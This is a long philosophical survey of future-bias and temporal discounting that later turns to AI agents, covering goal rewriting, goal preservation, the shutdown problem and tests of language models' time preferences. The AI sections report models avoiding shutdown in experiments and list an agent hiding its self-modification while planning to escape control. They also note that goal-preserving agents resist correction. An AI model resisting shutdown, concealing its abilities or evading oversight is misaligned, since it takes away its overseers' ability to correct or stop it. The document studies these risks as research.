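A defender of future-bias can reject premise 1. If Victoria cares more about future pleasure than past pleasure, it is natural for her to pay more for it. Dougherty replies that we should judge her behavior before thinking about cases like Parfit's, and that if her behavior seems irrational, we should become less confident that future-bias is rational. He accepts that this argument alone may not outweigh people's intuitions about Parfit's case, but hopes that several arguments together will.

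Victoria's behavior at the restaurant seems irrational, but perhaps not because of her future-bias. Once she has eaten, what she pays doesn't change the pleasure she has had. Her bias lowers the payment only because she thinks the owners are asking what the past pleasure is worth to her now. She could instead pay what the meal was worth to her beforehand and still wish it were yet to come. Similarly, her contribution to the cleanup does not shrink when she stops working, even if she then minds the unpleasant hours less.

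Another of Dougherty's examples avoids this problem. Victoria must choose between an hour of sunbathing and an hour of mowing the lawn. A tidy lawn is worth 15 to her, a future hour of sunbathing is worth 10, and a future hour of mowing is worth −10. Beforehand, sunbathing is worth 10 and mowing is worth 15 − 10 = 5, so she sunbathes. Afterwards, the pleasure and discomfort count for a fifth as much. Sunbathing is now worth 2 and mowing 15 − 2 = 13, so she wishes she had mowed the lawn.

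Bnefsi could not dismiss this regret as temporary, because no deadline will end it. But it is less obvious that Victoria is irrational here. People often wish they had spent a free afternoon on something with lasting results, even if they would have disliked doing it. If this wish is reasonable, it is a counterexample to premise 1.

Someone could agree with Dougherty about the restaurant but reject premise 1, because it applies to every experience, including those that nobody pays for or chooses. According to Kauppinen's principle, a person who acts on the value of an outcome must continue to value it in the same way. This principle could require Victoria to keep to the price she had decided on, but still allow Parfit's patient to hope that his operation is over. Dougherty's examples therefore show that future-bias could affect everyday choices and that some ways of acting on it are unreasonable,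 but not that the preference itself is irrational.

### Choices as evidence about past pain

Unlike Victoria, someone who does not know what has already happened to her may find evidence about it in her own choices. In *Thank goodness that's Newcomb*, Tarsney (2017) describes an agent who must choose between a greater pain in the past and a lesser pain in the future.

The case resembles *Newcomb's problem*, in which a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

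According to *evidential decision theory*, people should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains $1 million. According to *causal decision theory*, people should choose the act that would bring about the best results. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because her choice cannot change what is in them.

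A similar case, with illustrative numbers, shows how future-bias matters. A patient wakes up with amnesia and must decide whether to accept an hour of pain today. Yesterday, a predictor who is right nine times out of ten predicted her decision. He gave her ten hours of pain if he expected her to refuse, and none if he expected her to accept.

If she accepts, there is a 10 percent chance that she suffered for ten hours yesterday. Her expected pain is therefore one hour yesterday and one hour today. If she refuses, her expected pain is nine hours yesterday and none today. The table shows how she would weigh these amounts if she followed evidential decision theory.

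| Weight on past pain | Accept | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 2 | 9 | Accepts |
| One twentieth | 1.05 | 0.45 | Refuses |
| None | 1 | 0 | Refuses |

She accepts if she gives past pain more than an eighth of the weight she gives future pain. A causal decision theorist refuses no matter how much weight she gives past pain, because refusing spares her an hour of pain today and her choice cannot change what happened yesterday.

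But as *Bias Towards the Future* reports, Tarsney points out that future-bias can also affect a causal decision theorist if she thinks her choice *might* change the past. Suppose she thinks accepting has a 20 percent chance of preventing yesterday's ten hours of pain. Accepting then adds one hour of pain today and reduces yesterday's expected pain by two hours. She will accept if she is time-neutral, but refuse if she gives past pain less than half the weight of today's.

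Refusing makes it likely that the patient has had more pain in total. This shows that she is irrational only if we assume that past pain should matter to her as much as future pain. Tarsney uses his case to show that future-bias can affect which actions are rational. He also uses it to criticize philosophers who defend the bias as a useful rule of thumb on the grounds that people cannot affect the past, since a rule of thumb is no reason to ignore past pain when it is relevant to a decision. The other standard defense is that time passes, so Tarsney suggests that B-theorists, who deny this, may have to change their attitudes to past and future experiences substantially.

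Greene gives an example in which future-bias seems more clearly harmful. Guards torment a prisoner called Ben every day. From the second day on, God offers him a bargain each day. If Ben accepts slightly more suffering later that day, God will make it so that he did not suffer at all the day before. Ben refuses every time because he is future-biased, so he suffers every day. A time-neutral prisoner would accept each time and avoid almost all the suffering.

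Greene thinks this case makes future-bias much less appealing, but people may react differently to a single offer. *Future bias in action* quotes Dale Dorsey's prediction that few people would choose a less painful operation today to undo a ten-hour operation yesterday. The study's participants were still substantially future-biased when they imagined being able to affect the past.

The repeated offers make Ben's case more troubling. Before he goes to prison, all his suffering is in the future, so even with his future-bias he would want to accept every offer. Yet he refuses each offer when it comes. So even if past pain never matters to him, his choices lead to an outcome he wanted to avoid. Whether he is irrational depends on whether he has any reason, once in prison, to act on his earlier preferences.

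## Whether one person's preferences at different times must agree

Ben and the patient who takes two pills each do what they prefer at the time, and their preferences on one day conflict only with their preferences on another. The arguments against them therefore assume that a rational person's preferences at different times should agree.

### Keeping a desire and keeping a ranking

In the version of her case without pills, the patient faces either four hours of surgery on Tuesday or two on Thursday. On Monday she hopes for the shorter operation, and on Wednesday for the longer one, because it would already be over. On both days she wants as little pain as possible ahead of her, and she could express this wish in the same words, even though she seems to have changed her mind.

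Her now-indexed desire stays the same because the weight she gives a pain always depends in the same way on how far it is from the present. Her ranking of whole lives has changed, however. It would have stayed the same only if the ratios between her weights on all dates, including past ones, had stayed the same from day to day.

A person can also keep a ranking by changing a desire. As Podgorski points out, a hyperbolic discounter can stick to Monday's plan if she becomes more patient overnight.

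Hardly anyone can keep both their choices about the future and their ranking of whole lives consistent over time. Exponential discounting keeps the choices consistent, but the ranking stays the same only if the same curve also extends into the past. If a person's concern for a pain halves with each day of delay, it must double with each day into the past, so that yesterday's pain matters twice as much as today's. A future-biased person would need a curve that rises with time, and so would have to care more about a pain the further it lay in the future. The only other people who stay consistent in both ways are time-neutral.

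On Lewis's theory, the patient has one unchanging desire, because she ranks centered worlds the same way on both days, but the conflict remains. Two hungry people who each want the last sandwich for themselves have the same desire in this sense, which is why they compete. The patient's choices on Monday and Wednesday likewise affect a single life, so on Wednesday she can undo what she did on Monday.

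### Two principles that require agreement

The philosopher Brian Hedden examines two principles of agreement in his book *Reasons without Persons* (2015), and rejects both. *Bias Towards the Future* summarizes them:

- *Utility conditionalization*: a rational person's ultimate preferences do not change over time.
- *Preference reflection*: if you believe that you will later prefer A to B, you should prefer A to B now.

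Lenman (2017) explains in *Reasons without Humans* that ultimate preferences are preferences between complete possible worlds. Someone who cancels a booking after hearing bad reports of the restaurant need not violate the first principle. She has learned more about which world she is in, but she may still rank the worlds as she did before.

The patient violates the principle because she ranks the same two worlds differently on Monday and Wednesday. She would satisfy a version that applied only to centered worlds, but so would a hyperbolic discounter whose plans reverse every week. The principle can rule out such reversals only if it applies to worlds without a marked present.

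She cannot satisfy preference reflection while keeping her bias. Suppose she gives past pain a little weight. On Friday, when both dates are past, she will again prefer the two-hour operation, as most of the people Wheeler asked on a Friday did. On Monday she can foresee all this. Under the principle, she must then prefer the four hours, because she will on Wednesday, and also prefer the two hours, because she will on Friday. Anyone who expects their tastes to change and then change back faces the same conflict, so it is not specific to the bias.

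According to *Bias Towards the Future*, Hedden shows that people who violate either principle are predictably exploitable. Podgorski adapts one of Tarsney's cases to show how a future-biased person who doesn't mind risk could be exploited. A demon gives a prisoner, Tim, thousands of identical electric shocks over several days, until Tim loses count. On the last day, Tim can choose to have one more. The demon then sends a messenger back in time with instructions to give Tim 10,000 shocks if he accepts and 10,005 if he refuses. On the first day, the demon also offers to make the next three shocks painless if Tim agrees to two extra ones after his final choice.

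| First day's offer | Last day's shock | Painful shocks before the last choice | Painful shocks after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Accepts | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
| Refuses | Refuses | 10,005 | 0 | 10,005 |
| Accepts | Accepts | 9,997 | 3 | 10,000 |
| Accepts | Refuses | 10,002 | 2 | 10,004 |

On the first day, accepting the offer saves Tim one shock overall, whatever he does later. On the last day, refusing the extra shock leaves him with one fewer still to come, whatever he did earlier. He will refuse it if he gives past shocks less than a fifth of the weight of future ones. He then suffers 10,004 shocks, with two still to come at his last choice. The opposite choices would have given him 10,001, with only one still to come. He prefers that outcome on both days, but he will not reach it even if he foresees everything.

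Dougherty's contrast with changing political views applies to Tim too. On the last day, Tim still thinks his first-day ranking was appropriate for that day, because the same now-indexed desire led to both rankings. Dougherty quotes Lara Buchak's suggestion that someone who endorses the preferences of all her time-slices "ought to act like a unified entity over time."

Podgorski develops a similar argument about near-bias. He compares the argument to Kant's view that acting on a principle commits you to endorsing it for everyone. He argues that a person who is near-biased now is committed to endorsing the same bias at other times, even if she loses it tomorrow, and that it is irrational to endorse a pattern of preferences that would make her exploitable. Her fault would then lie in what she endorses at a single moment.

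The difficulty, again, is explaining what endorsement is. Suppose someone cares more about today than tomorrow, but equally about tomorrow and every later day. She should now want to be time-neutral in a year, because her later self would then make the choices she now wants it to make. So her bias does not seem to commit her to wanting the same bias later.

### Treating earlier and later selves as different people

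The usual economic account of rational choice doesn't require a person's preferences to agree over time. Lenman describes *expected utility theory* as advice for people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. One of these axioms rules out circular preferences. The axioms apply to preferences a person holds at the same time, so they don't limit how preferences on Monday may differ from those on Wednesday. Economists who object when people reverse their plans are adding a further requirement.

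Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that there are no basic requirements of this further kind. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* describes them as requirements that someone could violate without violating any requirement about a single time. Hedden's paper concerns beliefs, and his book extends the view to preferences. He makes two claims:

- What you ought to think at one time does not depend directly on what you think at other times.
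- Your beliefs about what you think at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about what other people think.

One objection is that people seem to be required to be consistent with their past and future selves in a way that they are not required to be consistent with strangers. Hedden imagines a physicist called Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, while physicists at a conference who hold the same range of views do not. Hedden argues that this is because the physicists have different evidence, and that if they all had the same evidence, as Frank does throughout the day, they too ought to agree.

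One of Hedden's arguments concerns personal identity. In his example, a machine in New York scans a woman's body, destroys it, and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she is either duplicate. Hedden thinks we can tell what each duplicate ought to believe from its evidence alone, without settling that question. He concludes that what people ought to believe does not depend on which earlier person they are identical to.

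Hedden also argues that what is rational for you depends on your present perspective. A traveler knows that a coin toss will decide whether she goes to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. She also knows that if she goes by sea, the guardians will replace her memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. She goes through the mountains, and on the way she is certain of it. But once she arrives, he thinks, she should be only 50 percent confident, because she would have the same memories either way. Her earlier certainty gives her no reason to remain certain.

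This second argument applies fairly well to preferences. If the hospital patient has forgotten by Wednesday what she wanted on Monday, it is hard to see why that ranking should constrain her. The argument from duplicates applies less well. What a duplicate should believe about quantum mechanics doesn't depend on who she is, but how much she should care about a past pain may depend on whether it was hers. Hedden allows a person's present beliefs about identity to matter as evidence, so this doesn't refute him. But identity is harder to leave out of a theory of self-interested preferences than out of a theory of belief.

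Like Dougherty, Hedden compares an exploited person's earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, but he thinks neither self need be irrational. One objection is that people care about their later selves, while the prisoners don't care about each other. Hedden replies that any concern people ought to have for their later selves should already be part of their present preferences. In his own examples, which involve bets, the two selves have the same interests and disagree only about how to promote them.

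Tim's earlier and later selves can agree about all the facts and still want different things, which makes them more like ordinary prisoners. But a time-neutralist will say that on the last day Tim should care about the earlier shocks because he suffered them. Comparing the two selves to strangers does not answer this objection, since a stranger's past pain would not be his.

Lenman argues that focusing on single moments suits belief better than action, because people's practical aims usually extend over time. One of Hedden's examples is a student who keeps changing her major and never finishes a degree. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Reasons without Persons* points out that her choice on any given day fits her wish to graduate, so Hedden's view seems to give no grounds for calling her irrational. The review suggests that she may be indecisive rather than irrational. According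 to Lenman, Hedden compares stable intentions to a good memory, which is useful but not required by rationality. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality imposes at least one requirement over time, to fill in the details of one's partial plans.

Hedden can explain why rational people's beliefs are usually stable, because he thinks any body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief. Someone who believes what her evidence supports at each moment will not behave like Frank. Hedden likewise claims that only one set of ultimate preferences is rational given a person's evidence. Lenman reports that Hedden favors an even stronger version, in which the same set is rational whatever the evidence.

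If this claim concerns ordinary possible worlds, it seems to rule out future-bias more directly than the principles Hedden rejects do. The patient ranks the same two worlds differently on Monday and Wednesday, and only one ranking of them can be rational. The claim could allow future-bias only if it concerned centered worlds, which specify a person and a time as well as a world. So even if rationality applies only to single moments, a future-biased person may be irrational at one of them.

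### What each side must accept about money pumps

A defender of time-slice rationality can say that Tim chose correctly on both days and that his extra shocks were a misfortune. Someone who thinks his preferences should agree over time will say that he is irrational, even though he did what he preferred each time.

However, requiring agreement does not settle which preferences Tim should have. If he were time-neutral, he would accept both the offer and the last shock, and suffer 10,000 shocks, the lowest total. But his preferences would also agree over time if, on every day, he gave shocks before the last choice a tenth of the weight of those after it. He would then refuse both times, as he had planned, and suffer 10,005 shocks, the highest total. Garfield, who cares especially about pain on Mondays, is consistent in the same way. To show that Tim should be time-neutral, we also need a reason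 not to care about dates, such as the arbitrariness argument.

Those who think exploitable preferences are irrational must also account for ordinary changes of mind. Podgorski points out that someone who prefers apples to oranges on Monday and oranges to apples on Tuesday will pay to swap one for the other and then pay to swap back. Lenman, adapting an example of Parfit's, describes a Russian nobleman who gives generously to liberal causes when young and to conservative causes when old. His gifts cancel out, so he might as well have kept the money. If such a loss proves irrationality, the nobleman is irrational. Dougherty can excuse the nobleman because he never endorses both sets of preferences, but then the case against Tim depends on the unclear idea of endorsement as well as on Tim's loss.

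Defenders of time-slice rationality must give up some familiar arguments. One is an argument for *conditionalization*, the standard rule for updating beliefs, which says that when you learn E, your new confidence in H should equal your earlier confidence in H given E. Hedden describes someone who thinks E is 50 percent likely, and H 75 percent likely if E is true, but whose confidence in H will be only 65 percent if she learns E. On different days, a bookmaker can offer her bets that each seem fair at the time but together guarantee that she loses $5. Hedden accepts that this loss does not show she is irrational. He rejects conditionalization as a basic requirement, partly because it does not allow people to become less certain of what they have forgotten.

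They must also give up the money-pump argument against Jones, whose preferences between three flavors of ice cream are circular. She loses money only because she makes her swaps one after another. If a trader offered her all the swaps as a package, she would see that she was paying to get her own vanilla back, and refuse. But her preferences also have a fault that involves only a single time. If she has to choose one of the three flavors, whichever she picks, she will prefer one of the others. This fault seems reason enough to call her preferences irrational without the money-pump argument.

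Richard Pettigrew, whose view Podgorski discusses, thinks exploitation shows that a person is irrational only when some alternative would be better from all of her actual perspectives. A hyperbolic discounter could avoid exploitation by becoming time-neutral. But if her only choice were between five units of pleasure now and ten in a month, she would then wait for the ten, even though her present preferences favor the five. Becoming neutral is therefore not better from all of her perspectives. For the same reason, exploitation does not seem to show that Tim is irrational. If he were time-neutral and faced only the last day's choice, he would accept a shock that, as a future-biased person, he would rather avoid.

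## Artificial agents whose goals refer to now

A hyperbolic discounter who expects to change his mind tomorrow can bind himself in advance or plan around the change, but he cannot simply decide to care about time differently. An artificial agent might be able to do so, because its goal may be a formula that it can edit. Designers also choose such formulas, and a small difference in how a formula refers to time can determine whether an agent ever carries out its plans.

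### Moving horizons and fixed dates

A designer who wants an agent to care only about the near future could give it what Lattimore and Hutter call a constant horizon or a fixed lifetime. A constant horizon refers to the present step, k. It gives equal weight to rewards in that step and the next H − 1 steps, and none to later ones, so w(k,t) = 1 when t − k < H. A fixed lifetime gives equal weight to all rewards before a fixed date m, so w(k,t) = 1 when t < m, regardless of k.

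The two designs can look alike at the start. If H is 2 and the fixed date falls just after step 2, both agents initially count only steps 1 and 2. Lattimore and Hutter describe a situation in which the two agents act differently. An agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows the longer the agent waits: 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, and n/(n + 1) at step n.

| Step | Reward for collecting now | Reward for collecting at the next step | Two-step horizon | Fixed date after step 2 |
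|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | Waits | Waits |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | Waits | Collects 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | Waits | – |
| 100 | 100/101 | 101/102 | Waits | – |

The agent with the moving horizon always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything. The agent with the fixed date stops at step 2 because step 3 does not count. If step 10 were the last to count, this agent would plan from the start to collect 10/11 at that step, and would do so.

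Lattimore and Hutter contrast the moving horizon with exponential discounting, which avoids endless delay. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, collecting at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 is worth 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58 respectively, as judged from step 1. The agent therefore plans to collect at step 3, and it still prefers to do so when step 3 arrives.

The agent that waits forever is naive, and a sophisticated agent with the same two-step horizon would not do so. If it predicts that it will wait at the next step, it collects now, because it gives no weight to anything later. If it predicts that it will collect at the next step, it waits. It therefore has two stable plans. It can be willing to collect only at odd steps, in which case it takes 1/2 immediately, or only at even steps, in which case it takes 2/3 at step 2.

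Many programs use moving horizons. For example, a game-playing program may look a fixed number of moves ahead on each turn, so its horizon moves forward as the game goes on. Lattimore and Hutter say that this rarely seems to cause serious trouble, presumably because few games reward endless postponement.

Fixed dates also have drawbacks. The designer must know in advance how long the agent should run, and the agent has no reason to protect anything that matters only after the date. An agent that counted only rewards before 2030 would have stable plans, but those plans could include using up, on the last day of 2029, whatever people would need the next morning.

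### Rewriting a hyperbolic goal

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent with hyperbolic weights has a reason to change them. Its choice on Tuesday may be a mistake by the weights it had on Monday. If it can edit its goal, it can prevent this by making its later self keep those weights.

The agent originally gives a reward t days from now a weight of 1/(1 + t). Miller and Yampolskiy's rewritten weight is 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the agent rewrote its goal. On Monday m is 0, so the weights are the same as before. On Tuesday m is 1, so the agent values a reward of 16 that day at 16/(1 + 0 + 1) = 8 and a reward of 30 on Wednesday at 30/(1 + 1 + 1) = 10. It gave the rewards these same values on Monday, so it waits for the 30.

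The rewriting works because t + m, the number of days between the rewriting and the reward, stays the same as time passes. The agent's goal therefore weights a reward by its date and no longer by its distance from the present.

The day of the rewriting still matters. If the agent had waited until Tuesday, it would have made permanent the weights by which 16 beats 30. The rewriting also makes the agent more patient over time. On Monday, delaying a reward from that day to the next halves its value. A year later, a day's delay reduces the value by only about 0.3 percent. This matches what the agent wanted on Monday, when it already cared almost equally about any two neighboring days a year away.

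Miller and Yampolskiy expect that an agent whose goal emerged unpredictably would almost certainly have inconsistent preferences, because most ways of discounting are inconsistent. But we can't infer which discounting formulas training is likely to produce by counting the possible ones.

They also give several reasons why an agent might not rewrite its weights:

- Its creators may have prevented it from changing its goal, perhaps because they believed the goal was safe.
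- It may dislike changing its goal, or the change may conflict with other things it wants.
- It may be able to bind its later self in another way. For example, it could leave that self with less intelligence or information, so that following the earlier plan would be the safest choice.
- It may be planning to escape human control and not want to reveal that it can change itself.
- It may be racing to capture resources and unwilling to lose even a few nanoseconds.
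- It may have no single measure of elapsed time, because clocks run at different rates when they move fast or are near a massive object.

Secrecy and haste explain only why an agent would delay the change, and delay has a drawback, because the agent will then fix a later day's weights instead of its current ones. The problem with clocks could make two copies of an agent disagree. Suppose one copy returns from a fast voyage having counted 9 days since the rewriting, while the other has counted 99. Another day's delay reduces a reward's value by about 9 percent for the traveler, but by only about 1 percent for the other copy. The agent could avoid this by specifying in advance which clock counts, so relativity seems to complicate the rewriting without ruling it out.

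### When an agent preserves its goal

Rewriting a goal may seem to conflict with the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that intelligent agents would try to preserve their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions also pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that this holds when the agent foresees how changing itself would affect its later actions and judges the results by its present goal.

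An agent that plays chess through a text interface illustrates the conditions. It discovers a command that would replace its goal of winning with a goal that every possible outcome fully satisfies.

| What the agent does | Response to the command |
|---|---|
| Judges the future by whatever goal it will then have | Uses it, since every outcome will then seem perfect |
| Judges by its present goal, but ignores how the change would affect its later moves | Is indifferent, so it may change itself by accident |
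| Judges by its present goal and foresees its later moves | Refuses, since it would stop trying to win |

Everitt and colleagues assume exponential discounting throughout, so an agent that keeps its discounting formula also keeps its ranking of future outcomes. A hyperbolic discounter can keep only one of them. If it meets both of their conditions, then on Monday it will foresee the choice it would make on Tuesday, judge that choice by Monday's weights, and change the formula. Omohundro's reasoning usually supports leaving a goal alone, but here it supports editing it. A naive hyperbolic discounter would see no need to change the formula, because it would not foresee that its ranking will shift.

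After the rewriting, the agent's weights are consistent, so the usual reasoning applies and it has a reason to resist further changes. This could be a problem for its designers because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent that protects its present goal will also resist attempts to correct it. Their theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess player might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that had not happened.

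### Whether future-bias would face the same pressure

Neither Miller and Yampolskiy nor Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that cares less about the past than about the future, so the following is an inference from their arguments. An agent that gave past rewards a twentieth of the weight of future ones would ordinarily have no reason to change this, because the weight it gives to past rewards does not affect its choices.

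The agent could have a reason to change if, like Dougherty's patient, it disliked risk and was unsure what had already happened to it. The patient takes both pills, although on Monday she wants not to take Help Late on Wednesday. An agent in her position could rewrite its weights on Monday so that Tuesday's pain would still count fully on Wednesday. After it took Help Early, its total pain would be either 4 hours 31 minutes or 3 hours 31 minutes. Help Late would widen this gap from one hour to two, so the agent would refuse it.

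After this change, the agent would give full weight to everything from Monday onward and a twentieth of that weight to everything before Monday, however much time passed. It would still not be time-neutral, because its future-bias would have become a preference about dates, much as the hyperbolic discounter's impatience did. So even an agent that made its plans fully consistent might care very little about part of its past.

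### Patience and shutdown

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) examines why it is hard to design an agent that works competently, shuts down when someone presses a button, and does not try to influence whether anyone presses it. One of its theorems is that more patient agents, meaning those that care more about the future, are willing to give up more now to prevent or cause a later shutdown.

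The published version of *The shutdown problem* gives the example of an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be useful, the agent should be patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1. Suppose it also does not care whether it shuts down just before or just after a step in which it finds nothing. It will then prefer finding nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 facts at step 1 and shutting down before step 2. It will therefore give up the 50 facts if it has to do so to prevent the shutdown.

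The theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes and that its preferences are not circular. Some agents might prefer shutdown and give up something else to bring it about, so the theorem does not imply that every agent will want to stay on.

How much an agent loses by shutting down depends on its discount factor. Suppose an agent cares only about finding facts, finds 10 at every step, and would otherwise run indefinitely. With a discount factor of δ per step, it would lose 10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ + … = 10δ/(1 − δ) by shutting down after the current step.

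| Discount factor per step | Facts it would give up now to keep running |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Up to 10 |
| 0.9 | Up to 90 |
| 0.99 | Up to 990 |

Moving horizons and fixed dates create different incentives. An agent that always counts the current step and the next 19 has 190 facts to lose at every step. An agent that counts everything through step 100 has 990 to lose at step 1, but only 10 at step 99 and none at step 100. A hyperbolic agent that rewrote its weights would become more patient over time, so it would give up more to avoid the same loss.

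Thornley suggests that developers could try to make agents impatient by rewarding them more for finding facts early. But impatience makes an agent less useful. An agent with a discount factor of 0 would give up nothing now to benefit its next step, and since each action begins a new step, it could hardly plan at all. Thornley says the key question is whether people can ensure that interfering with the button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

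*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) argues that such results do not show that an agent about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down. Thorstad mainly criticizes another of Thornley's theorems, which assumes that the agent does not mind tampering with the button in itself. He compares the agent to his dog, who likes to eat things found on walks but drops them when told to. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. An agent that cared about people's wishes would also have a direct reason to obey.

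The theorem about patience does not use the assumption that Thorstad criticizes, but his reply also affects the example about facts. If the agent considered defying a request as bad as losing 200 facts, it would not give up 50 facts and defy the request to gain 101. Thornley doubts that anyone could currently be confident that they had trained such an aversion to be strong and general enough. Thorstad answers that developers would need to train this particular aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. They therefore disagree mostly about what else the agent cares about, which its discount rate does not determine.

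Patience also matters in a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad discusses. An agent in an unfamiliar situation can shut down or move to other states, some of which it can keep returning to. Krakovna and Kramar take any set of rewards that favors shutdown and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for one of these recurring states. If the agent is patient enough, meaning its discount factor is high enough, the new set of rewards favors staying on. If there are many recurring states, many such swaps are possible, so shutdown is best under only a small share of the possible sets of rewards.

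Thorstad objects to their assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that leads to the best performance in training. He points out that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. This objection seems strong, since training is useful only if what an agent learns carries over to new situations.

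Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, a patient agent has more to gain by staying on, but it may have other reasons not to resist shutdown.

Experiments on shutdown do not show that patience causes models to resist it. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 percent or less for GPT-5 and o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. The models may have been trying to finish their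 task, which requires no concern for the distant future.

Another approach is meant to remove the incentive without making agents impatient. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to move around a grid and collect coins. They rewarded the agents for having no preference between longer and shorter runs, and for collecting as many coins as possible in a run of any given length. Thorstad objects that this could make agents much less useful. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers a hundred. An agent that chooses each half the time collects 50.5 coins on average, instead of the hundred it could collect by always choosing the long run.

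### Training rates and learned preferences

The discount rate that developers use in training determines how much a later reward counts in favor of an earlier action. This influences what the agent learns, but the agent may not end up with a goal that contains the same rate. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

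If developers give an agent more reward for finding facts early, it might learn to care less about later facts, or it might learn to work quickly while still caring equally about all facts. These two agents could earn the same rewards if training never included a choice between fewer facts now and more facts later. But they might behave very differently when someone wanted to shut them down.

The discount rates used in training also usually apply to steps, not days. Even with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, an agent that takes a thousand steps a day gives a reward a day away only about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one. If the same agent ran ten times faster, that figure would fall below 0.01 percent.

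### What language models choose

Language models have no discount formula that researchers can read, so researchers usually ask them to choose between hypothetical payments. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after various numbers of months. For each delay, it estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and larger models generally fitted such a curve better than smaller ones.

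The researchers conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But the shape of the curve alone does not show this, because a hyperbolic discounter with a large κ cares little about anything beyond the next few days. Errors in valuation could also produce the curve. Researchers could test for such errors by giving models Enke and colleagues' task with shrinking payments.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a 27-question test that psychologists use to measure discounting. The models' discount rates were between an eighth and a third of the human rate. The table shows their default rates and what these imply about a payment of $100 in 30 days.

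| Who answered | Daily discount rate κ | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison group | 0.013 | $72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $95 |

These rates make the models look very patient, but a second method gave different results. For each question, the researchers varied the delayed payment to find the amount at which a Qwen model changed its answer. The smaller model's switching points implied an average rate of 0.076, about thirty times its rate on the original test and well above the human rate. The larger model changed its answer on only 8 of the 27 questions.

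Asking the models to explain their reasoning did not make them consistent. When asked to do so, the smaller model preferred $31 immediately to $620 in a week. When the researchers asked the larger model to answer as a heroin user and explain its reasoning, it chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 original questions, although real heroin users discount more steeply than other people. It once chose $54 in 117 days over $54 that day, on the grounds that waiting might help with impulse control.

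Other studies also found that models' choices do not follow a simple discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the extra payment for waiting. Waiting should become more attractive as the extra payment rises relative to the delay. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern, so a single rate cannot describe their choices even if it fits the average.

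*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) compared models' choices after prompts that encouraged a focus on the future with their choices after prompts that encouraged a focus on the present. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments when the prompt favored the future, but only partly adapted their choices to different people and places. An assistant should adapt to a user who is saving for retirement or needs money for rent, but this flexibility makes it harder to tell what the model itself prefers.

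Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller payment would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model they studied most closely, still chose the larger one about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the payment that would arrive in time 95 to 100 percent of the time.

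This test has a correct answer, so it measures whether a model can follow a stated deadline. A score doesn't show whether the model has a stable preference about time or how much it cares about the future. Some of the high scores came from a crude rule, in which the smaller Claude models switched abruptly between the short-term and long-term options. This rule stopped working for longer deadlines.

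The researchers also changed Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's choices by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. The most effective setting raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Developers might eventually use such methods to control an agent's patience, but stronger changes made the model's writing worse.

People's hypothetical choices about money can be informative. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) compared paid and hypothetical choices in laboratory, field and online experiments, and found that they gave the same results. Researchers cannot assume the same of language models. A person who imagines receiving $100 next month knows what it is like to wait and to spend money. A model usually has no use for the money and does not wait for it, so its answer may be a prediction of what a person would choose.

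These answers still matter when people ask a model for financial advice. They are weaker evidence of what an agent would do during a long task, or of what it would give up to avoid shutdown. A better test would give an agent a limited number of actions and let it use some of them on preparation that would help it later. Researchers could ask it to plan this choice in advance, then check whether it kept to the plan.

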